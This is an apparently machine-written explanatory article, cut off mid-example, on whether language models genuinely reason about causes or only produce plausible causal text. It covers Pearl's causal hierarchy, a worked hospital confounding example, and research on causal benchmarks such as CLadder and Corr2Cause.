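# Whether language models track causes or only produce plausible reasoning text

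## What it means to track a cause

Causal reasoning is reasoning about what causes what, such as whether a drug cures a disease, how a price rise will affect sales, or whether an accident would have happened on a dry road. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists study it, and they now have a mathematical language for stating causal questions exactly. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text that reads like causal reasoning. They point out common causes, propose experiments and explain why one event led to another.

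Researchers disagree about whether language models work out their answers from the causal facts of a problem or only produce plausible text, meaning text that fits how people write about a subject, whether or not it is correct. It is hard to tell which view is right because people often write true things, so plausible text is often correct.

### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text. At each position, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the word that follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that word slightly more probable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other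 techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing what this simple process produces. The process rewards accurate prediction of what people wrote, whether or not what they wrote is true.

Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out steps at length before it answers. That text is its written reasoning, also called its chain of thought.

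The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the difference between tracking a cause and producing plausible reasoning with two models' answers to a riddle. The correct answer is a coffee bean. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then explained how a sugar cube fits each line (it looks dark once it is in the coffee). This response had everything an explanation usually has, but its conclusion was wrong. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the same lines and settled on coffee.

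An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, uses tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and receives the results. The scaffold is the program around the model that sets its prompts, tools and memory. Agents matter for causal questions because they can act on something and observe the result, while a model that only answers a prompt has to rely on that prompt and what it learned in training.

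### Structural causal models and the three rungs

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each is produced by its causes and by chance. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) formally defines it with four parts: background variables that stand for everything outside the model, variables inside the model, a function for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the equations into a causal graph.

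An intervention, written do(X), sets a variable from outside, as an experimenter does. In the model, this means replacing the equation that normally produces X with a fixed value and leaving every other equation unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate how observing differs from intervening with two dice, where X is their sum and Y is their difference. If the observed sum is 2, both dice must show one, so the difference is certainly zero. Now suppose the person announcing the sum reports 2 whatever the dice show, which is the intervention do(X = 2). This does not affect the dice, so the chance of a zero difference is still one in six.

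A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate without one causing the other. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in a given case if something had been different. To evaluate one, the reasoner keeps the background conditions that fit what actually happened, changes the equation for whatever is supposed to differ, and recalculates the result.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl ordered causal questions into three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual, or seeing, doing and imagining. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, gives the example of a shop whose sales records show that people who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, which is an association. The same records cannot settle what would happen if the shop doubled its price, a question about intervention, because customers may behave differently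 under the new price. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether this headache would have stopped without the aspirin. Information from a higher rung answers questions on the rungs below it. But Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one rung almost always leave questions on the next rung up unanswered, unless the reasoner adds some knowledge of how the variables cause one another.

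### One hospital, three questions

Consider a hospital where half of the patients are severe cases and half are mild. Doctors give a treatment to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Among severe patients, 50% recover with the treatment and 40% without it. Among mild patients the figures are 90% and 80%. Severity therefore affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers, which makes it a confounder. Assume that it is the only one. For 1,000 patients, the numbers come out like this:

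| Group | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 320 | 80% |

A question on the first rung is how likely a patient is to have recovered, given that the patient received the treatment. Of the 500 treated patients, 200 + 90 = 290 recovered, or 58%. Of the 500 untreated patients, 40 + 320 = 360 recovered, or 72%. Treated patients did worse by 14 points overall, even though they did better by ten points within each severity group. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It arises here because 80% of the treated patients are severe cases, compared with 20% of the untreated.

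On the second rung the question becomes: what share of patients would recover if the hospital treated everyone? The intervention do(treat) deletes the doctors' rule for choosing patients. It does not change how many patients are severe, so each severity group now counts by its share of all patients, one half:

P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(not treat)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60

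The treatment raises recovery by ten points. The first-rung figure of 58% uses the same two recovery rates but weights each group by its share of the treated, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9. Weighting each group by its share of all patients instead is called back-door adjustment. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) presents it as an instance of the do-calculus, a set of rules for turning a second-rung question into first-rung quantities where the graph allows it. The graph allows it here only because the hospital recorded severity. Without that column, only the 58% and 72% would be available, and they would not determine the effect.

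A harmful treatment can also look helpful. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of people who took a drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. Yet survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if nobody did. The people who took it survived more often because doctors prescribed it mainly to patients with a symptom that only people with natural resistance to the disease show.

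The third-rung question is whether a particular severe patient who received the treatment and recovered would have recovered without it. Neither the table nor a perfect trial can settle this, since nobody can go back and withhold the treatment from the same patient. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows how far data can narrow the answer. If no confounding remains within a severity group, the probability that the treatment was necessary for the recovery is at least the difference between the two recovery rates, divided by the rate among the treated. For severe patients that is (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5, or 20%. The upper limit is the smaller of the recovery rate with treatment and the failure rate without it, divided by the recovery rate with treatment. For severe patients that is 0.5 / 0.5, or 100%. For mild patients the limits are 0.1 / 0.9 and 0.2 / 0.9, or about 11% and 22%.

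The range for severe patients is so wide because very different equations fit the same table. Suppose each severe patient has a random number between 0 and 1. In one case, treated patients recover if their number is below 0.5, and untreated patients recover if it is below 0.4. Only the patients between 0.4 and 0.5 needed the treatment, and they are one in five of those who recover with it. In a second case, the rule for treated patients is the same, but untreated patients recover if their number is above 0.6. Untreated recovery is still 40%, but now everyone who recovers with the treatment would have failed to recover without it, and the treatment prevents recovery in the patients above 0.6. We cannot distinguish these two cases from trial results alone. Tian and Pearl show that the lower figure is exact if the treatment never prevents a recovery, which is an assumption about the mechanism.

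*Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) recounts an objection to Pearl's ladder from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who argues that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning, so the line between the second and third rungs is blurred. He may be right about the concepts, but the distinction is still of some use to anyone who has to produce an answer, because the two rungs require different information. Calculating the 70% required only the arrows and the recorded rates, while the question about the single patient required the equations themselves.

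### A test: change the facts, then change the words

A model tracks a cause when its answers change as the causal facts of a problem change and stay the same when only the wording changes. Hospitals provide many opportunities to test both conditions.

Suppose treated severe patients recover 20% of the time rather than 50%. Then do(treat) gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 55%, which is below the 60% without treatment, so the answer to "does the treatment help on average?" should change to no. If instead doctors begin to assign the treatment by coin toss, the second-rung answers should stay at 70% and 60%, and the first-rung answers should move from 58% and 72% to 70% and 60%.

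A harder variant keeps every number in the table but changes the causal structure. A coin flip decides who gets the treatment, and "severe" describes the patient's condition a week later. The treatment raises the share of severe patients from 20% to 80%. Severity is now an effect of the treatment and in turn affects recovery, so adjusting for it would be a mistake. Treating everyone gives 58% recovery and treating no one gives 72%, so the treatment does harm. A model that had only learned to adjust whenever a table is split into subgroups would get the first hospital right and this one wrong.

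Changes of wording include renaming the treatment, reordering the sentences and replacing "recovery" with a made-up word. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) tests this half of the criterion with a program that replaces the variable names with placeholders such as X1. The program is meant to leave the causal graph, the probabilities and the right answer unchanged. A reasoner that works only from the graph and the numbers should give the same answer to both versions.

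Rewording has to preserve the meaning, though, which is hard to do. One of Yu and Zhou's examples gives the chance of a ringing alarm as 42% for people who do not drink coffee and 66% for people who do, then asks whether drinking coffee raises the chance. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, answered yes with near-total confidence. After the renaming, the question asked whether "X2 coffee" raises the chance, and the model answered no with about 55% confidence. The premises still described people who drink coffee, so the reader had to guess that X2 means drinking, and this could explain some of the model's trouble. Yu and Zhou acknowledge the awkward grammar but argue from their wider results that it is not the main cause of the errors.

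A single correct answer is weak evidence that a model tracks a cause. When asked whether the treatment in the first hospital helps, a model can answer yes because it computed 70% and 60%. It can also answer yes because treatments usually help, because textbook discussions of Simpson's paradox tend to favor the subgroup figures, or by guessing, which gives the right answer half the time on a yes-or-no question. Yu and Zhou argue that benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, have the same problem when every question is in everyday English, because calculation and word association then predict the same scores.

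In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) altered questions from CLadder, a widely used test that states a causal graph and some probabilities and asks for a yes or no. They deleted numbers needed to calculate the answers. If the models relied only on calculation, their accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it stayed 11 to 21 percentage points above that. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models are unlikely to be doing formal causal reasoning at all. The deletion by itself supports only the narrower claim that some of the accuracy comes from something other than calculation. A model could still calculate when the numbers are there and guess well when they are missing.

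A model can also answer wrongly when its internal activity contains the right answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 80 questions about whether one thing causes another. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, recovered the right answer from an early layer 97% of the time. The model's own answers were right less than 40% of the time, whether the options were yes and no, true and false, two letters, or the Chinese equivalents of yes and no. By the criterion above, which is based on answers, this model does not track the cause, but it does hold information about the causal direction.

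The criterion concerns function, and leaves open whether a language model is conscious or understands a hospital the way a doctor does. A spreadsheet containing the adjustment formula would still give correct answers if the numbers in the first hospital example changed, but it would fail if severity became an effect of the treatment. The range of problems over which a system's answers follow the facts therefore also matters.

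### Six abilities behind one question

Clarke and colleagues stress that causal competence has several parts, and a language model's success at one part does not imply success at another.

The most basic way to track a cause is to know causal facts, such as that smoking causes cancer or that doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first. Text is full of such statements. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), a paper on training models to choose interventions, argues that a language model absorbs the patterns in how scientific writers state causal claims, and that these patterns reflect real causes because the writers understood them. A model that relies on this knowledge gives the right answer about a typical hospital but the wrong one about a hospital where doctors don't treat the sickest patients first.

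Calculating from a stated model is a different skill. Here the question supplies the graph and the numbers, and the language model must calculate the 70% from them. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), CLadder-style tests measure little else, because the problem already contains everything needed for the answer. Real documents are less explicit. In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish both recalled knowledge and formal calculation from contextual causal reasoning, which means extracting a causal chain from a passage such as a patient's record. Their benchmark also has three levels, but the lowest tests whether a model can identify causes that the passage states or implies, such as what brought on a patient's heart trouble. That already goes beyond association, the first rung of Pearl's ladder, so a "level 1" score in METER and a "rung 1" score in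 CLadder measure different things.

An analyst estimating effects from data starts without a causal graph. Given a file of 1,000 patient records, the analyst must decide whether to adjust for severity, choose a method, and report how uncertain the result is. A model might state the adjustment formula correctly and still adjust for the wrong variable.

If the records fit more than one explanation, someone has to work out which experiment would distinguish between them. In the hospital, assigning the treatment at random would stop severity from affecting who gets treated, and recording severity before and after treatment would show whether the treatment changes it.

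When the result comes in, beliefs should change by the right amount. A small trial that slightly favours the treatment should raise confidence in it a little, and Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the size of the change. A model may design a sensible trial and then ignore the result.

Finally, a model can report the reasons for its answer, but the report may be wrong. For example, it may write that it adjusted for severity when its answer came from the general association between treatment and recovery. Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reports what determined the answer. Faithfulness differs from accuracy because a model can misreport how it reached a correct answer or truthfully describe a faulty method.

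## What a model can learn about causes from text

In pre-training, a language model only learns to predict what people wrote. It never runs an experiment, such as giving a drug to some patients and withholding it from others. Some researchers conclude that a system trained this way cannot track causes, whatever its size. Others reply that much of what people write is about experiments, and that a network may learn to model the process behind a text because this helps it predict the text.

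### Generation as a walk on a graph

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes text generation as a random walk. Each word is a point with arrows to the words that may follow it, and each arrow has a probability. The model draws the next word according to these probabilities, moves there and draws again. After "smoking causes" it might go to "cancer" six times in ten and to "wrinkles" once in fifty. On this account, a conclusion is the point where the walk stopped, and a false statement is not a malfunction, because true and false continuations are drawn from the same distribution. Larger models estimate the probabilities better, but they are still estimating what people tend to write next.

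The paper also lists seven differences between human and machine judgement, one of which concerns causes: people reason with causal models, and language models rely on correlations in text. (The authors call the overall result Epistemia, a condition in which plausible wording replaces the weighing of evidence.)

In the formula that Quattrociocchi and colleagues give, each step of the walk depends on the whole context so far, not only on the current word, as the term "graph" suggests. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10⁹⁴ possible contexts of just 20 words, so most contexts of even that length are new to the model, and the network has to compute the probabilities rather than look up stored ones. Describing the output as a walk on a graph doesn't specify how the network computes them. It might match phrases, or it might take the hospital's figures from the prompt, do the back-door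 adjustment and put nearly all the probability on "70%". The output would be a walk on a graph either way, as would the output of a program that did nothing but that adjustment and printed its answer word by word.

The argument establishes that next-word prediction does not reward truth as such, but whether a given network tracks causes is an empirical question. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite studies in which models did substantially worse on unseen or hypothetical causal relationships. Those results are evidence against causal tracking in the models studied, but they don't follow from the argument.

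Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human ratings only adjusts a model's statistical tendencies. The worry is reasonable, because a rater may prefer a fluent wrong answer. But training that uses an automatic check of a calculation or a program does reward correctness, which next-word prediction does not. Bareinboim and colleagues list reinforcement learning as the kind of machine learning that belongs to the second rung, since the learner acts and observes the result. However, a model that changes a line of code and observes the program fail has intervened only on a program. What it can learn about patients still depends on what people have written.

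### What records alone cannot settle

The causal hierarchy theorem is about data, so it applies to any learner. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate it with two structural causal models of a treatment and recovery. In both models, two fair coins, A and B, are flipped for each patient. In Model 1, patients get the treatment if A shows heads, and they recover if B shows heads. In Model 2, patients get the treatment if the coins match. They recover if A shows heads, and the treatment would also cure patients with tails on A and heads on B.

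| Coins A, B | Model 1, observed | Model 1, if treated | Model 2, observed | Model 2, if treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tails, tails | untreated, ill | ill | treated, ill | ill |
| tails, heads | untreated, recovered | recovered | untreated, ill | recovered |
| heads, tails | treated, ill | ill | untreated, recovered | recovered |
| heads, heads | treated, recovered | recovered | treated, recovered | recovered |

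Each row has probability one quarter, so the four combinations of treatment and outcome are equally common in both models. The two hospitals' records therefore look the same, however many patients they cover. Yet treating everyone gives 50% recovery in Model 1 and 75% in Model 2. The patients in Model 2 who would benefit from treatment are those with tails and heads, and they never get it under the hospital's usual rule.

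The theorem assumes a finite number of variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. For a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models, there is zero probability that data from one rung can answer every question on a higher rung. The step from observation to intervention has no exceptions: for every model, there is another that produces the same observations but different effects, so more data and computing power do not help. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives the same result and describes it as essentially a way of stating that correlation never implies causation without assumptions.

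*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems with n variables in which a description of fixed length can answer every observational question. Answering questions about interventions can require a number of bits that grows with the square of n, even with unlimited observations. The paper gives this as one reason why predictive training need not produce competence with interventions. The result is a worst case for this family, so it doesn't estimate the gap for ordinary systems such as a hospital.

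Causal inference is still possible despite both results, because some knowledge of the causal graph can supply what the data lack, as it did in the first hospital. A language model can also learn causal facts from reports of experiments. A file of treated and untreated patients is first-rung data. Suppose, however, that a journal article reports a randomised trial in which 75% of patients recovered with the treatment and 50% without it. A reader of that report has only observed text, but the text contains a second-rung fact about patients. This fact rules out Model 1, which no quantity of hospital records could do.

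The theorem still applies to how the text came to be written. A corpus might be full of praise for a drug because the drug works or because its maker pays for articles, and no one can tell which from word frequencies alone.

### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this route a loophole in the theorem and base their account of language models on it. A person can learn that temperature falls with altitude by fitting a model to measurements from many places or by reading an encyclopedia. The paper counts learning from the measurements as understanding and learning from the encyclopedia as merely knowing.

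One of their examples starts from a published correlation of 0.79 between countries' chocolate consumption and their number of Nobel laureates per head, which national wealth could explain. In a simplified version, a coin decides whether a country is rich. A rich country has high chocolate consumption if a second coin shows heads, and many laureates if a third does. Poor countries have neither. One country in four then has many laureates, but the share rises to one in two among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, because all of those are rich. Making a country eat a lot of chocolate would leave its chance of having many laureates at one in four. A reader could not work this out from the observed figures alone, but could if also told that wealth drives both, because that supplies the causal graph.

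Zečević and colleagues call a system a *meta* structural causal model if its ordinary observations contain the answers to interventional questions about another system. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it best reduced its training error. Such a model would repeat causal facts from its training text, and false claims too if the text contained them.

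To prove the conjecture in "Causal Parrots", someone would have to identify the process that put the causal facts into the training text, show that reciting them minimises the training error, and show that models do give these facts as answers. "Causal Parrots" describes the first two steps as infeasible or close to it, and tests only the third. Some of its results fit well with the idea that models repeat causal facts from their training text. GPT-3 answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. When the prompt described that answer as what most people say and continued with "but in reality", GPT-3 completed it correctly, although the facts about the metal and the feathers were the same.

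Other results are harder to interpret. The researchers asked 20 questions about chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right, and 100% once the prompt contained worked examples. GPT-4 got all 20 right without examples, but an earlier version of the questions had been public before its training. GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, again without worked examples. It is unlikely to have read that one of these causes another. A defender of the conjecture could reply that GPT-4 had picked up the general rule that causes of causes are causes, which may well be right. Six questions are very few, but applying a rule to unfamiliar things is more than reciting, and it passes part of the test for tracking a cause.

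Models also did badly at plain recall, which should be easy for a parrot. Zečević and colleagues asked about every pair of variables in six published causal graphs. On a graph about cancer, GPT-4's answers differed from the reference by about seven arrows on average, roughly the same as GPT-3's. The wording of the questions may explain part of the error. Three of the five wordings ask only whether two things are causally connected, so a correct "yes" does not show which way the arrow points. The researchers conclude that the models are weak parrots at best. Their argument shows that a model can give right answers without inferring causes from measurements, but it does not rule out that a network trained on text learns something more general than the sentences in it.

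### Learning to experiment by reading

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that passive learning is not always learning from observational data, because a passive learner can read the results of other people's experiments. The internet has many such accounts, in bug reports as well as journals, in which people describe what they changed, what happened and why they think it happened. The paper asks whether a learner could pick up the practice of experimenting from this material and then use it on a system the material never described.

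Their simplest test has five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph in every round. An expert program sets each variable in turn, works out the graph from the results, and then makes the intervention that most increases a chosen target. The researchers trained a network purely to imitate recordings of the expert. In all the recordings, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. They then let the network act on its own on graphs in which D was the main influence on E. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's more closely than four simpler rules did. Two of those rules used correlations, and the other two picked whatever had produced the biggest value or change during the experiments. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the network learned to experiment on exactly those five, including in combinations that its training had left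 out.

This does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the network learned a procedure from the recordings and got the facts about each new graph from its own interventions. A follow-up experiment confirmed that observing the variables at test time did not work as well as setting them.

The researchers also tested a real language model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which was trained only to predict the next word. They described a game in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and the player earns a reward for picking the object that is the odd one out on one hidden dimension. The player first alters objects to find out which dimension counts, then makes a final choice. The prompt contained four example games in which the hidden dimension was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then play games in which the third dimension counted, provided the examples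 included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had selected the example games for how well they worked on the two familiar dimensions. The result therefore shows what Chinchilla can do with a carefully built prompt, but is weak evidence of what it would do when a user asks an ordinary question.

Explanations also had a strong effect in the smaller networks. The researchers trained some of them on scenes in which the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards alone could not show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when the unique colour, shape and texture belonged to different objects. Ordinary text contains many explanations, and this experiment suggests that they can resolve ambiguities that events alone leave open.

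Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are small and have no loops, that the possible experiments are few, and that the expert behaves almost perfectly. They also discuss theoretical work by Ortega and colleagues on what goes wrong when the expert acts on information that the learner cannot see. Suppose doctors treat patients because of a symptom that they never write down. In their notes, "treated" is then a sign of severe illness. If a model continues such a note and itself writes that the patient was treated, it may then predict a poor outcome, as if its own choice were evidence about the patient. Imitation alone does not remove this confusion between observing a treatment and choosing one.

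### What robust behaviour requires

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes well with changes to its environment must have learned a causal model. The proof works by recovering that model from the agent's decisions.

In a version of the hospital example, an agent bets on whether a patient will recover and wins a point if it is right. The hospital treats everyone, 70% recover, and the agent bets on recovery. Then a second illness strikes a random share q of patients and prevents them from recovering. The recovery rate drops to 0.7 × (1 − q), and the best bet switches to no recovery when this rate falls below one half, at q = 2/7, or about 29%. If the hospital treats nobody, the starting rate is 60% and the switch comes at q = 1/6, or about 17%. An onlooker who saw only these two switching points could calculate the 70% and the 60%,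 and therefore the effect of the treatment.

The theorem extends this idea to all the variables that affect the agent's payoff, under the following assumptions:

- Every variable has finitely many values, and the set of variables includes all common causes. The agent need not observe them all.
- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff. Prediction and diagnosis qualify. Choosing a treatment does not.
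- Some change in the environment would change the best decision.
- The agent decides optimally under every *local* intervention, meaning one that resets or shifts a variable without regard to the others, and under every random mixture of these.

The causal graph and its probabilities can then be recovered in almost all environments, except for finely tuned cases. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best ones, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough for deciding well after such changes.

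A language model that answers questions could meet several of these conditions, because a prompt can describe what has changed and the answer usually doesn't alter the facts of the problem. The hardest condition to meet is making near-optimal decisions under all the mixtures. Qwen2.5-14B made an error even when the causal facts stayed the same, reversing its answer about coffee and alarms after Yu and Zhou replaced the variable names. Stronger models can be tested on only a sample of the possible changes, which are unlimited. So the theorem doesn't prove that any current language model contains a causal model. It does rule out a view sceptics might otherwise hold, that a system could be robust to every such change and have learned only correlations.

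"Learned" here means only that the agent's decisions, taken together, contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model. An enormous table listing the best bet for every possible change would also satisfy the theorem. This limitation matters to someone who wants to know how a network works inside, but much less to someone who only wants to know whether its answers follow the facts.

Agents that act on their environment need a different theorem, since their decisions do affect what happens next. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals. Let δ be the largest shortfall in the agent's success rate, as a fraction of the best possible rate, and let P be the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of P whose error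 is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is one half and the agent completes sequences of 101 sub-goals at least half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.1. An agent that does this well on long tasks must therefore have learned an accurate model, even if it often fails. By contrast, an agent that only ever aims for the next state provably need not have learned any such model, even if it chooses perfectly.

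A next-word predictor fits this short-sighted class only loosely, because it doesn't choose actions to bring about states. A language-model agent with a long task is also a loose fit for the other class, because the theorem covers only environments that the agent observes completely, whose rules never change, and in which every state can be reached from every other. A hospital doesn't meet the last condition, because a patient's death can't be reversed.

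### Boards, streets and orbits

These arguments do not rule out that a network trained on sequences could form a model of whatever produced them. Researchers have looked for such a model in settings simple enough that they know what the correct model is.

Othello-GPT is the best-known positive case. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT network on about 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. It was given only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, and it learned to predict legal moves almost without error. The researchers used probes to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, with an error rate below 2%. Because probes can detect information that a network never uses, they also altered the activity to represent a different board. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. Researchers who trace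 circuits in full-size language models rely on the same kind of intervention.

The training data in this experiment were unusually favourable for learning about causes. Each move is an action on the board, and a random generator chose the moves, so a list of moves, unlike most text, resembles the record of a long randomised trial.

Vafa and colleagues showed in 2024 that a network can predict well and still learn an inaccurate map. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. The networks nearly always proposed a legal next turn, but when the researchers reconstructed a street map from those proposals, it contained streets that do not exist, some passing over others. Forcing a detour at about 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from nearly all to around two thirds. Networks trained on random routes instead of efficient ones learned better maps, perhaps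 because random routes show what happens after turns that a sensible driver would never take.

In 2025 another team led by Vafa trained a network to predict the positions of planets. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) describes a network the size of GPT-2, trained on 20 billion tokens that recorded a planet's position at regular intervals, with each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins. The predictions were highly accurate, but gravitational force did not appear in the network's internal representations. When Vafa's team trained it further to output forces, the formula that best fitted its answers did not resemble Newton's law.

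Liu and colleagues found that part of this failure arises because the network treats the bins as unrelated symbols, so it has to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. In the released network, the internal map of positions was poor. The best linear estimate of the coordinates from this map had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit. A network that represents distances inaccurately can hardly compute a force that depends on them.

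They then trained networks of their own on plain numerical coordinates, adding a little noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. Everything now depended on how many past positions the network could see:

| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When the network was given 100 positions, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit so far and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. When it was given only two, it computed the force, as in Newton's mechanics. So the earlier negative result does not show that this type of network cannot represent a physical cause. But the researchers got the Newtonian version by using their knowledge that two successive positions are enough to determine the next one. The network that fitted ellipses also predicted better over long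 stretches because it was less affected by noise, so the researchers would have kept it if they had judged by accuracy alone.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network which computes forces would handle situations far outside its training, but they did not test this. Their planets all circle a sun of the same mass, so neither network had to predict an orbit around a heavier one. Giving the planet a sudden push would be a fairer test than changing the sun's mass. The network that takes two positions as input should recover almost at once, since the positions after the push contain all the information it needs. The other network's input would still include dozens of points from the old ellipse.

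## Answering causal questions put in words

Most people who ask a language model about causes ask in words which of two things causes the other, whether a treatment would help, or what would have happened otherwise. Since 2023 researchers have built large sets of such questions, and several recent models now answer more than 90% correctly on the best known set, CLadder. Such a score is weaker evidence that a model tracks causes if something else in the questions could have led it to the right answers.

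### Which causes which

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT models the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. The pairs came from the Tübingen collection, a standard test for statistical methods. *CausalEval* (2024), a survey of causal reasoning in language models, lists the results. GPT-3.5 got 81% right, and 86% when a system message described it as a helpful assistant for causal reasoning. Rewording the question to require step-by-step reasoning raised this to 89%. GPT-4 got 96% with that wording, better than the statistical methods had done.

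The statistical methods and the language models were given different information, though. A statistical method receives columns of measurements and has to infer the causal direction from their shape, without knowing what they stand for. The language models received only the variables' names, and anyone who has read that mountain tops are cold can get the first pair right from those. Zečević and colleagues object that a high score obtained without looking at the data does not show an ability to infer causes. They add that the collection has only 108 pairs and that its compilers do not guarantee the answers. The 96% is good evidence that GPT-4 knew many causal facts, but the test provided no way to change those facts and check whether the answers would change with them.

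Recall is also a problem for tests that use published causal graphs. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) describes checking for it by showing the model part of a dataset and asking for the rest. If the model reproduces the missing part exactly, it has almost certainly memorised it, because reasoning can't recover the exact contents of a real-world file. If it fails, the dataset may still have been in the training text, because memorisation also depends on the size of the model and how often the text appeared.

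### From correlations to causes

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced real variables with letters so that models could not rely on recalled facts. Each question in their benchmark, Corr2Cause, lists every correlation among two to six variables, states that no other variables are involved, and proposes a causal claim. The model has to decide whether the claim follows.

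Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. Only one causal graph fits, with arrows from A to C and from B to C, so the claim "A directly causes C" is valid. Now suppose all three pairs correlate, but A and C become independent once B is known. Three graphs fit: a chain from A through B to C, the same chain in reverse, and B as a common cause of A and C. The claim "A directly causes B" is true in only one of them, so it does not follow.

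A program produced more than 200,000 such questions by listing the possible graphs and grouping those that imply the same correlations. It marked a claim as valid only if the claim holds in every graph in the group. Only 18.57% of the claims are valid, so a model that always answered "invalid" would be right 81% of the time. This makes plain accuracy a poor measure.

Jin and colleagues tested 17 models, from the BERT family to OpenAI's GPT series, and found that all of them performed close to chance. Training on the questions helped only when the test questions resembled the training ones. The trained models failed when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the claims. They therefore did not meet the second condition for tracking a cause, since the causal facts had stayed the same.

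A later experiment suggests that part of the difficulty was knowing what to do first. The PC algorithm, a standard method, starts by linking every pair of variables, removes the links that the independences rule out, and then works out the arrows' directions. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) gave models these steps one at a time, adding each answer to the next prompt. Performance improved in all five models tested, and the improvement persisted when the researchers changed the names or the phrasing. The models could evidently carry out more of the steps than their earlier scores suggested, although the researchers had chosen the procedure for them.

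### How CLadder makes a question

Jin also led the team that released CLadder later in 2023. According to *CRAwDAD* (2025), CLadder was meant to fix a weakness in earlier tests of everyday causal knowledge, which had no formal rules of construction and so could not distinguish reasoning from repeating familiar patterns. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes the parts of a CLadder item: a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, a query from one of Pearl's three rungs, a program that computes the answer, and a template that turns everything into English. The generator can produce new questions on demand, including some that use invented words for variables and others that contradict what people know about the world.

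In one question, 71% of patients not assigned a drug have low cholesterol and 48% have a sister. Among patients assigned the drug, 76% have low cholesterol and 8% have a sister. Will having a sister increase the chance of low cholesterol?

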